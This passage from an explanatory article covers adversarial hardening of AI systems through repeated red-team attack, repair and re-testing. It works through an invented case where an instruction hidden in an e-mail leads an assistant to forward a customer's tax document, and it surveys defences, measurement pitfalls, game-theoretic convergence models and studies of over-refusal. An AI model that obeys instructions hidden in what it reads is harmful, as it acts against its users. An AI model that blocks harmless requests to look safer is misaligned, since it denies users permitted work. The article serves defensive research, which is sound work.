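# Repeated attack, repair and re-testing as a way to harden AI systems

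## What a round of attack, repair and re-testing consists of

Adversarial hardening is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system, repairing the failures this reveals, and attacking the repaired system again. Developers apply it to chatbots and to agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. One pass is a round, and repeated rounds make up a hardening cycle. The people or models that attack are the red team, and those that defend and repair are the blue team. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency began using red teams in the 1980s to probe classified computer systems, and AI developers adopted the practice from computer security.

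Most attacks in this field are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests with little change. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content an agent reads, such as a web page, to divert the agent from its user's task.

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Microsoft, 2024) is an early description of the whole cycle, which it calls "break-fix". Microsoft's developers collected safety data, trained the model on it, ran benchmarks, passed the best candidates to an independent red team, and used the team's findings to choose data for the next round. They reported that several rounds addressed many more risks than a single training job usually does.

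### One round, with an e-mail assistant

Suppose a company offers an assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises it, and drafts and sends replies. A customer asks for a summary of unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to forward a tax document to an outside address, and the assistant does so. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the danger with much the same scenario.

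A round begins with setting the rules. The company decides that its red team may write the body of one incoming message but may not change the customer's request or the assistant's settings. It lists 20 goals, such as forwarding a document or deleting an appointment, allows five attempts at each, and counts an attempt as successful only if the forbidden action takes place. The limits matter because an attacker who could rewrite the customer's request would not need a hidden instruction. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets comparable limits for OpenAI's automated attacker of the same name. The attacker may alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, may query the defending model a limited number of times, and gets no credit for an attack that breaks the rules. Unlike an outsider, it sometimes sees the defender's whole run after an attempt.

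The red team then writes messages, watches what the assistant does, and revises them. Forty of its 100 attempts succeed. The team records all 100, along with the assistant's version and settings.

The blue team sorts the forty successful attacks by cause, because many share a cause and each cause calls for a different repair. In 25 cases, the assistant mistook text in a message for an instruction from the customer. In ten, a screening model missed the injected text because it read only the opening of long messages. In the remaining five, the assistant only prepared a draft, but the mail software sent it without anyone's approval.

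The blue team can use adversarial training, which changes the model's weights by training it on attacks that succeeded against it or an earlier version. The assistant may learn something general about orders that arrive by mail. This repair requires a training run and then a full re-test, because new weights can alter any behaviour. Later training can also undo the repair.

The blue team can add a classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it labels as harmful. This doesn't change the assistant, and the team can retrain the classifier separately. However, the classifier adds computation to every message and blocks some harmless ones.

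The easiest repair is to change the model's instructions, for example by adding a paragraph that tells it to treat mail as information and never as orders. This takes minutes, but it relies on the judgement of the model under attack.

Finally, the team can narrow the permissions of the surrounding system, so that nothing goes to a new address until the customer confirms. This limit holds even if an attack misleads the model, but it makes the assistant less useful, and customers who see many confirmation requests may stop reading them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how useful the system remains after such repairs, how often it asks for approval and how much overhead monitoring adds. It also proposes including attacks aimed at the person who approves the requests.

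Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared defenses in several of these places on one task, protecting three secrets in the model's instructions. Their automated attacker sent ten attacks per round and learned from the replies. Input screening failed at round 39, extra security rules failed at round 49, and the most durable arrangement of instructions lasted until round 277. A filter written in ordinary program code, which blocked any answer containing text from the instructions, leaked nothing in 500 rounds.

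The paper's conclusion that a model cannot guard itself is stronger than its results support. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but even the worst leak scored too low to contain one secret. The filter's perfect record is also partly due to the scoring, because the filter and the scorer both looked for literal text and a disguised secret could have escaped both. Several of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells tools for such tests. Still, the order of the results is what one would expect, because a check in code cannot be persuaded. Such a check suits a known secret far better than the open-ended question of whether an e-mail is a trick.

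After making its repairs, the company tests the assistant again. It repeats the recorded attacks, has the red team devise new ones, and gives the assistant a large set of ordinary mail. The mail must include harmless messages that contain requests, such as "please send this to your accountant", because real correspondents write them. If the assistant now ignores all such requests, the repair has damaged the product.

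The Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory turned this decision into a formal rule in *Safin-1.5* (2026). Its automated loop collects attacks that work on the current model, tries out many training recipes on a small scale, and trains the most promising in full. A candidate replaces the current model only if three conditions hold:

- attacks succeed less often on it than on the current model;
- its compliance with harmless requests is no more than a set tolerance below that of the very first model;
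- the same holds for its ability to follow instructions.

Comparing each candidate with the first model rather than the previous one keeps small losses from adding up. If each version could score one percentage point below the previous one, the model could lose ten points over ten rounds without ever failing the test. The recipes can also mix in examples from earlier safety training so that new training does not undo old repairs. The loop stops when no candidate passes or when it reaches a preset number of rounds. If no candidate passes, the search has found no further acceptable repair, but the model may still be vulnerable.

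Majumdar and colleagues insist that human teams must also track each finding, rank it by risk, repair it, and verify that the repair has caused no new problem. Without these steps, they argue, the exercise is merely performative.

### The flywheel claim

The company could instead respond to the 40 successful attacks by blocking the one outside address, closing the ticket and waiting for the next complaint. This is patching, and it makes the assistant slightly safer but produces nothing that helps the next red team.

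According to the flywheel claim, each round produces attack data, tools, skill or a stronger attacker, which makes later rounds more productive. Wallace and colleagues expect that a more robust model will give the next attacker a better training signal, and that the stronger attacker will then help to harden the next model. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the same work, calls this a "flywheel for safety" and presents it as the answer to the limits of human red teams, which need a lot of time and cannot produce attacks in the volume that training requires. OpenAI's earlier post on Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, describes a "compounding cycle" that makes attacks more difficult and costly.

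A system can become harder to break even if each round of attack and repair does not make the next one more effective. *Safin-1.5* describes its loop as recursive only in a bounded sense, because the model and the collected attacks change from round to round while the search procedure and the acceptance rule stay the same. The next round starts with a repaired model and some stored examples, but not with a better attacker unless somebody adds one.

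A company can test whether its process is a flywheel, in which each round makes the next more productive, by giving two attackers the same repaired assistant and the same budget. One attacker gets everything the earlier rounds produced, and the other starts fresh. If the first finds twelve distinct faults in 50 hours and the second finds four, the earlier rounds have made this one more productive. If both find four, the earlier rounds have made the assistant safer but haven't made this round more productive. Counting failures per round can't settle the question, because a hardened system should produce fewer of them. Even a flywheel may reach a plateau, after which further rounds no longer lower the attack success rate.

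### What the measures can show

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, on which the attacker succeeds, and the choice between the two can affect the rate more than the quality of the defence does. In the invented round, 40 of 100 attempts succeeded. If those successes fell on 14 of the 20 goals, the rate is 40% by attempt and 70% by goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% on the best of 392 answers and its rival scored 31% on a single answer. Wallace and colleagues use both definitions in one paper. In one experiment they count the goals reached at least once, and in another they average over attempts.

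A person or a model must also judge whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge with 80% accuracy on both. If the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, their measured failure rates can be 60% and 46%.

A test can also credit a defence for attacks that the model refused on its own. In *ACEA*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) ran a deliberately minimal defence for thirty rounds and obtained a perfect defence rate, even though the model had refused every attack and the defence had blocked none. Their platform therefore reports separately how often the defence itself acted. When a defence blocks an attack, the platform still generates the model's answer, withholds it and scores it to distinguish weak attacks from dangerous ones.

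Cost to break is the number of requests, hours or dollars that an attacker needs before a success. It is informative when the success rate is close to zero, and it measures something a defender can realistically change, which is how much effort or money an attack takes. Short tests understate the danger. In tests by Deep and colleagues, none of the defences placed in front of the model had reached the study's threshold for a critical leak after 25 rounds, and the collapses that came later were sudden. Cost to break also depends on the attacker, since a more skilled one may need a tenth of the effort.

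A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can block far more harmless messages than attacks. If 20 of 200,000 daily messages carry an injection, a classifier that catches 90% of them stops 18, but at a false positive rate of 0.5% it also blocks about 1,000 harmless messages. Every success rate should therefore be reported with a false positive rate, as Microsoft's figures in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* illustrate. The cycle cut harmful output on the red team's prompts by 75% on average. On a separate benchmark, the small Phi-3 model refused 96.5% of harmful prompts but also 26.4% of harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% and 2.4%, so the trade-off varies between models. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can seem safer by refusing more or doing less, and reports that GPT-5.6, which it hardened with GPT-Red,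 kept its normal capabilities.

Suppose the attack success rate on the e-mail assistant falls from 40% in the first round to 10% in the second. The repairs may have worked, or the best attackers may have been absent from the second round. Re-testing the repaired system with a fixed set of recorded attacks, called static replay, can distinguish between these explanations. Each cell below gives the number of successful attacks in 100 attempts.

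| What happened | Round 1 attacks, original assistant | Round 1 attacks, repaired assistant | Round 2 attacks, repaired assistant | Round 2 attacks, original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better defence | 40 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Easier attack | 40 | 37 | 10 | 12 |

The headline fall is the same in both rows. In the lower row, the old attacks work almost as well as before, and the new ones would have failed against the original assistant too. Wallace and colleagues made the same kind of comparison within a single training run, testing different versions of the attacker against different versions of the defender. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, which is evidence that the attacker became stronger, at least on the one task they plotted.

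Replaying only successful attacks can make a repair look more effective than it is, because models do not answer identically each time. If the company keeps only its 40 successful attacks, and each works about half the time, about 20 will fail on replay even against an unchanged assistant. The company should keep the failed attacks too, and run the whole set on the assistant both before and after the repair.

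Replaying recorded attacks cannot reveal new ones, so a round also needs adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence they face. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Replayed and adaptive attacks can have similar success rates. When Wallace and colleagues reran attacks that people had written for a 2025 contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, while GPT-Red, using new attacks in the same kind of scenario, succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

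An adaptive test does not replace the fixed one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, sometimes scored lower than a simple stock attack, partly because its rules forbade it to fall back on known attacks as a real adversary would. The sensible figure for each goal is the higher of the two scores. An adaptive attack may also fail just because it is a bad attack. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence, tried an automated attacker that received no usable feedback and so could not improve, and the paper does not count that attacker's failure as evidence of robustness.

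All these tests are proxies for success in live traffic, the rate at which real attackers get through to real users. That rate reflects the whole product, including safeguards that laboratory tests of a bare model leave out, and it includes attacks using methods the red team never considered. OpenAI feeds techniques it observes in the wild back into its own loop. But a company can count only the attacks it detects, so the live figure would omit a case where an assistant forwards a tax document and nobody notices.

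## When repeated rounds settle, and at what level

Suppose the company with the e-mail assistant has run ten rounds, and the attack success rate has stayed near 8% for the last four. Its engineers might say that the process has converged. They could mean that it has reached a plateau, where further rounds no longer lower the measured attack success rate, or an equilibrium, where neither attacker nor defender can do better by changing only its own strategy. A customer would probably take "converged" to mean that no failures remain.

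Failures can remain at a plateau or an equilibrium, and an equilibrium can lie at any attack success rate, including a high one. The rate may be flat because the red team has run out of ideas, because an automated attacker keeps repeating a few tricks, or because each set of repairs introduces as many faults as it fixes. Experimenters have measured plateaus in automated loops of attack and repair, but a flat rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

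### Counting faults in and out

Let exposure be the number of distinct faults that an attacker could use. One round changes it as follows:

exposure next round = exposure × (1 − share found × share of found closed) + newly opened

The example below uses invented figures and does not describe any real system. The assistant starts with 100 faults. In each round, the red team finds 30% of the existing faults (the share found), and the blue team permanently repairs 80% of those (the share of found closed). Repairs, new features and updates to the AI model open six new faults each round.

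| Round | Exposure at start | Found | Closed | Newly opened | Exposure at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 82 |
| 2 | 82 | 24.6 | 19.7 | 6 | 68.3 |
| 3 | 68.3 | 20.5 | 16.4 | 6 | 57.9 |
| 10 | 31.3 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 6 | 29.8 |
| Long run | 25 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 25 |

Exposure approaches 25, which is the number of faults newly opened each round (6) divided by the share of all faults closed in a round (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24). This level doesn't depend on the starting number, so an assistant that began with only ten faults would get worse each round until it also had about 25. At that level, the red team still finds seven or eight faults per round and the blue team still closes six, so both teams look productive although the assistant gets no safer.

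If no new openings appear, the same teams reduce exposure from 100 faults to 76, 57.8 and 43.9 over the first three rounds, and to less than one after 17. So in this model, whether exposure falls toward zero depends only on the new openings.

The attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as on exposure. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding any given fault in a day, the daily chance of finding at least one is 63% with 100 faults and 22% with 25. For an attacker with a 10% chance per fault, the same reduction in faults lowers the daily chance only from almost 100% to 93%. Different attackers will therefore measure different success rates at the same plateau.

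For the flywheel claim to hold, the share of flaws found must rise from round to round, or finding the same share must take less effort. The share closed should also rise, if experience teaches the blue team to repair causes instead of single cases. The number of newly opened flaws must at least not grow, even though a productive red team leads to more repairs and each repair can break something.

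Suppose the share of faults found rises from 30% to 40%, 50% and 60% over four rounds. Exposure then falls to 82, 61.8, 43.1 and 28.4, compared with 50 after four rounds at a constant 30%. If the share found stays at 60%, the long-run level is 12.5 instead of 25. Even if the red team found every existing fault and the blue team closed them all, the six new faults introduced each round would remain. So past some point, a stronger attacker helps less than a development process that introduces fewer faults.

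### Two attacks and a defence that can cover only one

The bookkeeping model treats faults as a stock that the red team draws down. It doesn't account for the possibility that a repair against one attack may make another attack work again, and that the attacker may notice. A small game can model both possibilities.

An attacker can hide an instruction in either half of a long message. The assistant's screening model has time to read only one half, and the attack succeeds if the model reads the half without the instruction.

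| | Screening reads first half | Screening reads second half |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in first half | fails | succeeds |
| Attack in second half | succeeds | fails |

Suppose the blue team responds only to the latest attack. An instruction in the first half gets through, so the team sets the screening model to read first halves. The attacker moves to the second half and succeeds, the team switches the model to second halves, and the attacker moves back, in a cycle that never ends. Each repair cuts the success rate from 100% to zero on a replay of the attack that prompted it. But the success rate at the start of every round is still 100%, so the process has reached a plateau without reaching an equilibrium.

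A blue team that looks at the whole history will see that attacks arrive in both halves about equally often. It can then have the screening model read a randomly chosen half of each message. If the model reads the first half with probability *p*, an attack there succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and an attack in the second half succeeds with probability *p*. The attacker picks the larger probability, which is never below 1/2 and equals 1/2 only when *p* = 1/2. If the attacker also chooses between the halves at random, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the game settles into an equilibrium in which half of all attacks succeed.

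That 50% is a rate per attempt. An attacker who may send five messages gets at least one through with a probability of 97%.

More rounds of the same game cannot lower the level, because the defender is already using its two options as well as possible, but a new kind of defence can. If the company buys a faster screening model that reads whole messages and misses 30% of hidden instructions wherever they are, the attack success rate falls to 30%. If the new model misses 60%, the company should keep the old arrangement. Asking the customer to confirm every new address would lower the level further, because it doesn't depend on where the instruction is hidden. A new kind of attack can raise the level. If attackers can also use an attachment, and the screening model can still check only one of the three places, it can stop at most a third of the attacks, and the level rises to 67%.

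The game must also limit what the defending blue team may do. Otherwise, the team could win at once by having the assistant ignore all mail.

### Procedures that answer the whole history

In 1949 George W. Brown proposed fictitious play, a general version of answering the whole history. Each player counts the opponent's past choices and picks the single strategy that would do best against that record. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this method converges to the value of any two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The value is the result that each side can guarantee itself on average by mixing its strategies well. In the screening game, the value is an attack success rate of 50%.

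The attacker's record gives a lower bound on the value, and the defender's record gives an upper bound. Robinson showed that both bounds approach the value as play continues. Suppose the attacker and defender take turns in the screening game. The attacker starts with the first half and returns to it whenever the two halves look equally good, while the defender breaks ties in favour of the half attacked last. After three rounds, each side has chosen the first half twice and the second half once. An attacker that picks at random from its own record will succeed at least 33% of the time, and a defender that does the same will let through at most 67% of attacks. After 101 rounds, the bounds are 49.5% and 50.5%.

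The moves in this example are the same as in the endless cycle (first half, second half, first half again), but the average over the record settles. To benefit from this, a company must deploy the mix of defences, not only its newest one. With a language model, it could instead train one model on all the recorded attacks. If that model learns to resist all of them at once, the assumption that a defence can cover only one was wrong, and the level can fall below 50%.

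Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that modern textbook versions update the players' beliefs in a different order from Brown's original. This matters little here, because Robinson's proof covers both players who move at the same time and players who take turns, as a red team and a blue team do. In her numerical examples, play seemed to converge faster when the players took turns.

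Her theorem gives no useful guarantee of speed. If success counts as one and failure as zero, the constants in her proof guarantee that the bounds for a game with two attacks and two defences will be within ten percentage points of each other after 12,800 rounds. Adding a third attack raises that figure to about 4.1 million. These are worst cases, and real games usually settle much sooner. The screening game reaches the same ten-point gap in about ten rounds. Even so, the theorem doesn't show that a game will settle within the number of rounds a team can run.

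The double oracle method also answers the whole history, but it starts from short lists of strategies and extends them only when necessary. In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed it for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent places hidden sensors. An oracle in this sense is a procedure that finds the best possible reply to a given opponent. Each iteration has these steps:

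1. Solve the game exactly as if each side had only the strategies on its list. The solution is a mix of strategies for each side.
2. Find the attacker's best reply to the defender's mix, searching all possible attacks, and add it to the attacker's list.
3. Find the defender's best reply to the attacker's mix in the same way, and add it to the defender's list.
4. Stop if both replies were already on the lists.

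In the screening game, the lists might begin with an attack in the first half and a defence that reads the first half. The attacker's search adds an attack in the second half, and the defender's search then adds a defence that reads the second half. The next solution is the 50–50 mix. Neither search then finds anything new, so the method stops.

McMahan and colleagues proved that the method always ends at an equilibrium. Each iteration either adds a strategy or stops, and a finite game has a finite number of strategies. When the method stops, the upper and lower bounds on the game's value are equal. It can reach this point after considering only a small share of the strategies. In one of their tests, the opponent had 328 possible sensor placements and the method finished in 47 iterations, so it considered fewer than fifty of them. It took 8.4 seconds, compared with 104.2 seconds for solving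 the whole game at once. In other games, the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

A hardening cycle that stores its attacks and trains on all of them resembles this method, with the red team as the attacker's oracle. But the proof requires an exact best reply, and a red team supplies only the best attack it finds. If it finds no new attack, there may be none left, or the team may have searched badly. The guarantee for finite games also helps little, because there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000. Mathematicians have extended the result on fictitious play to somewhat inaccurate replies, but a company rarely knows how far its best attack falls short of the best possible one.

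### Training against the worst attack found

Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), put adversarial training for image classifiers into a form that builds the attacker into the training objective:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is a small change to the pixels. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the most damaging change allowed for the current model. The outer minimum is reached by the weights that do best when every image has its most damaging change. People therefore call training on this objective min-max training.

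If a developer could compute both parts exactly, a low value would be a guarantee against every attack in S. Neural networks are too complicated for that, so Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum. They started from a slightly altered image and repeatedly took small steps that increased the loss, returning to S whenever a step left it. This is a strong attack, but a stronger one may exist. Suppose the best possible attacks would succeed on 40% of inputs and the search succeeds on only 12%. Training can bring the 12% down to nearly zero, but the developer has no direct evidence about the other 28 percentage points. The true worst-case rate may also fall if the model has learned something general, or it may stay at 40%.

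The outer part is approximate too. Each training step adjusts the weights against attacks on the current version of the model, and nothing in the formula preserves its resistance to attacks on earlier versions. Training can therefore cycle, like the blue team that always answers the latest attack. Tests like those of Wallace and colleagues would reveal a pure cycle, because a later attacker would do worse than an earlier one against some versions of the defender, but GPT-Red showed little sign of this.

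The formula also describes a single model that the attacker can study before choosing an attack. In the screening game, a fixed defence loses every time, while a random mix of defences loses half the time. A developer that always deploys one model with fixed behaviour may therefore settle at a worse level than the equilibrium with mixing.

The set of allowed attacks is harder to define for text than for images. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the small adjustments that work on pixels don't carry over directly, and no simple measure of distance separates an acceptable rewording from a different message. Automated attackers for language models usually search by writing and revising whole messages. Training offers no assurance about attacks outside the chosen set. For example, if attackers can change only the body of an e-mail during training, success is no evidence that the system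 resists attacks through attachments.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

The bookkeeping model assumed that a red team finds the same share of the remaining faults in every round. Software engineers have argued about this assumption for decades, because it determines whether searching for flaws makes a system noticeably safer.

Faults differ in how easily a test triggers them, and *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) shows how this slows the gains from testing. If a bug affects a fraction *E* of all random tests, the probability that it survives *t* tests undetected is e^(−*Et*), which falls quickly. But a large program contains bugs with very different values of *E*. The easy ones disappear early, leaving those that tests seldom trigger. Summed over all the bugs, the chance of failure on the next test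 falls only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant that depends on the program and the scope of the testing. This result agreed with measurements of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

If *k* is 10, about one test in 100 fails after 1,000 tests, and about one in 1,000 after 10,000. The testers find about 23 bugs between the 1,000th and the 10,000th test. They need another 90,000 tests to find the next 23. Each tenfold increase in testing removes the same number of bugs, and the average time between failures grows at best in proportion to the time already spent testing.

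In a hardening cycle with rounds of equal length, the number of faults found in later rounds falls roughly in inverse proportion to the round number. To keep finding the same number in each round, the red team would have to double its cumulative testing every time. The cycle might keep the number steady if each round made the attacker much faster or much better at choosing where to look, but modest improvements would only slow the decline.

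Brady and colleagues also explain that a plateau can be misleading because a team tests the parts of a program it knows about and learns almost nothing about the rest. In their own work, they had seen debugging teams improve a program rapidly and reach diminishing returns, after which a new tester quickly found several important bugs. They recommend that different testers work in parallel instead of one after another, since each will then find bugs more often. Their main theorem, which they call a version of Murphy's law, is that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests, so the largest possible number remains to cause trouble when conditions change.

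These results assume tests drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with every failure traced and corrected. An adaptive attacker instead follows up near misses, so it may reach a rare fault far sooner than the formula predicts. This helps the company's red team, but it also helps outside attackers.

#### One attacker against a large testing team

In 2001 the security engineer Ross Anderson put numbers on the argument in *Why Information Security is Hard*. In his example, a large program has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, tests for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has 10 million hours of testing a year with help from laboratories and government agencies.

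With a million bugs, one appears for every 1,000 hours of testing, so Paddy can expect to find one bug a year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his inputs yield the lower figures, which strengthen his point. He also writes that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years. On the corrected numbers, the chance by then is still below 10%, and Brian would need about 69 years to reach an even chance. His 10,000-fold advantage in testing helps him little because the attacker needs only one bug and the two rarely find the same one.

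Anderson considers several things that could reduce the advantage of Paddy, the attacker, over Brian, the defender. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, but his task is still far easier than Brian's. A single repair might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the bugs are of one type and a new compiler eliminates that type, it removes as many bugs as Brian would in about 50 years at 10,000 a year. Designers can also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs.

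The last option is powerful because, according to Brady and colleagues, testing a *K*th part of a uniform program has the same effect on that part as *K* times as many tests on the whole. Suppose that only a thousandth of Brian's program is critical, with 1,000 bugs, and he spends all his time on that part. Each bug now appears after about 1,000,000 hours of testing on average. After his 10,000,000 hours, each has a 0.005% chance of remaining undetected, so he will probably have found every critical bug within the year. The same reasoning supports narrowing an agent's permissions, which shrinks the part of the system that has to withstand attack. Anderson doubted that software companies would accept such designs, because they make applications harder to build.

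#### The evidence from real software

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether the large effort spent finding and patching vulnerabilities had measurably improved software. If this work were depleting the flaws in a release, the rate of discovery should fall as the release ages. Rescorla examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no statistically significant decline in any of them. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they first appeared in a product. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery.

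Rescorla also pooled all the data, knowing that this would exaggerate any depletion, because recent programs cannot yet have old vulnerabilities. Even then the decline was slow. The paper gives the half-life of a vulnerability as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and its fitted exponential curve implies about 2.8. Rescorla did not claim to have shown that depletion never happens. His data were too noisy to rule out a constant rate of discovery, and they did not measure how hard people were looking, so a growing number of searchers could have hidden a shrinking stock of flaws.

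Rescorla is sceptical about finding flaws partly because a published patch alerts attackers to the flaw, which they can then exploit on every machine without the patch. He notes that finding flaws is easier to justify if a vendor can repair them without revealing them. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can often do this, because all its customers receive the repaired version at once, but a company that has released its model's weights cannot. Rescorla also limits his argument to new examples of known types of flaw, and allows that research into new types, or into automatic discovery and defence, may well be worthwhile.

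Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied in 2006 with better data on a single system. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. Over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, they counted 140 vulnerabilities. Of these, 87 were "foundational", meaning already present in the first version studied. They found strong statistical evidence that foundational vulnerabilities were being reported less often over time.

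Their counts show the pattern when grouped into three periods of about two and a half years.

| Period | Foundational vulnerabilities repaired | Vulnerabilities from later versions repaired |
|---|---|---|
| First five versions | 39 | 12 |
| Next five versions | 33 | 23 |
| Last five versions | 15 | 18 |

The number of remaining foundational vulnerabilities was falling, but new versions kept introducing others. The developers repaired slightly more vulnerabilities overall in the middle period than in the first. The decline was also slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for a foundational vulnerability. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* notes that depletion began later and proceeded more slowly than Ozment had first estimated in an earlier paper.

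OpenBSD is a favourable case, and Ozment and Schechter had no measure of the searchers' effort or skill either. They also counted some bundles of repairs as one vulnerability, which may make the trend look steeper. Still, their result counters the strong form of Rescorla's doubt by showing that a stock of flaws can shrink when capable people keep working on it. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, but the newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The improvement seems to come more from fixing old flaws than from introducing fewer new ones.

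At least 61% of OpenBSD's code stayed unchanged through all fifteen versions, so a repair made in 1999 was usually still in place in 2005. When a company replaces its AI model with a newly trained one, no comparable part of the old model carries over. The company can reuse its stored attacks and tools, but the new model may have different faults, and the company would then have to start a new search for them.

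### Conditions for rounds that build on one another

The models and the software record suggest what to look for in an actual hardening cycle.

1. The cycle keeps a memory of past attacks. The blue team trains and tests against the whole record, and an old attack that works again after a later repair is a sign that the process is going in circles.
2. Repairs generalise. A good repair stops attacks with the same cause that the blue team has never seen, as the compiler does for a whole type of bug. If only the recorded attacks fail afterwards, the team has closed single faults in a very large stock.
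3. The attacker keeps up. It adapts to each new defence and goes on finding kinds of failure that earlier rounds missed. If a newcomer quickly succeeds where the regular red team has stopped finding anything, the plateau reflected the limits of that team.
4. Each round opens few new faults. Repairs, features and new models must add fewer than the blue team closes, or exposure will stop falling however good the attacker is.
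5. False positives stay within a fixed bound, measured against the original system as in *Safin-1.5*.

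## Rounds with human attackers, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2022, three research teams ran hardening cycles in which paid workers looked for attacks. In 2023, a fourth team used a language model instead. None of the four teams ran more than four rounds.

### Workers against an offensive-language filter

In 2019, researchers usually tested filters for offensive language on fixed collections of single comments. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, showed that a good score on such a test meant little once people tried to beat the filter. Their classifier, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, scored 83 out of 100 on F1 on comments from the same source. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and most of the messages it flags are offensive.

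The method came from a contest in secure programming. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive, and won a point whenever the classifier labeled one as safe. They could win up to five points, with two tries for each. In each round the researchers collected 1,000 offensive messages, mixed them with 9,000 harmless ones from ordinary chats, and trained the next version on everything collected so far. From the second round on, a message won a point only if both the original classifier and the latest one labeled it as safe.

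The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 74% to 31% and then to 18%. If the workers in each round were about equally skilled, the classifier had become harder to beat.

The F1 scores below show how each version did on the attacks from each round and on the original Wikipedia comments.

| Test messages | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
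|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |

The zeros are by design, since each round's attacks are the messages that fooled those versions. The repairs mostly lasted, and the final version did almost as well on the oldest attacks as the version before it. But the round 1 version caught some of the round 3 attacks, while its successor missed them all. Retraining seems to have brought back a few weaknesses that an earlier version had fixed.

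The classifier also became more likely to flag harmless comments. On the Wikipedia comments, the final version caught 86% of the offensive ones, up from 82%, but only 71% of the comments it flagged were offensive, down from 85%. These figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 1.5% to almost 4%, so some of the added resistance may have come from flagging more comments of every kind.

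Workers had to give up obvious attacks to beat the classifier. When Dinan and colleagues asked for offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18% of the messages contained profanity, compared with only 1.2% in round 3. Even in the first round, attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and remarks that are offensive only to someone who knows certain facts about the world. A classifier trained on 3,000 of the ordinary offensive messages scored 42 on the attacks from all three rounds, while the one trained on attacks scored 68.

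The researchers then had workers write replies within a conversation, where an innocent sentence can be cruel because of what came before it. The average score rose again to 2.89. The size of the jump is uncertain, because that score corresponds to success on about 35% of tries, while a separate count in the paper gives 77%. Either way, three rounds of repair on single messages had left the system largely open to this kind of attack. After retraining, a version that read the whole conversation scored 66 on the new attacks, compared with 59 for one that read only the last message.

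*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) described repeated red-teaming and hardening as a commonly adopted framework and cited this study as an example.

### Three rounds of a "never-ending" process

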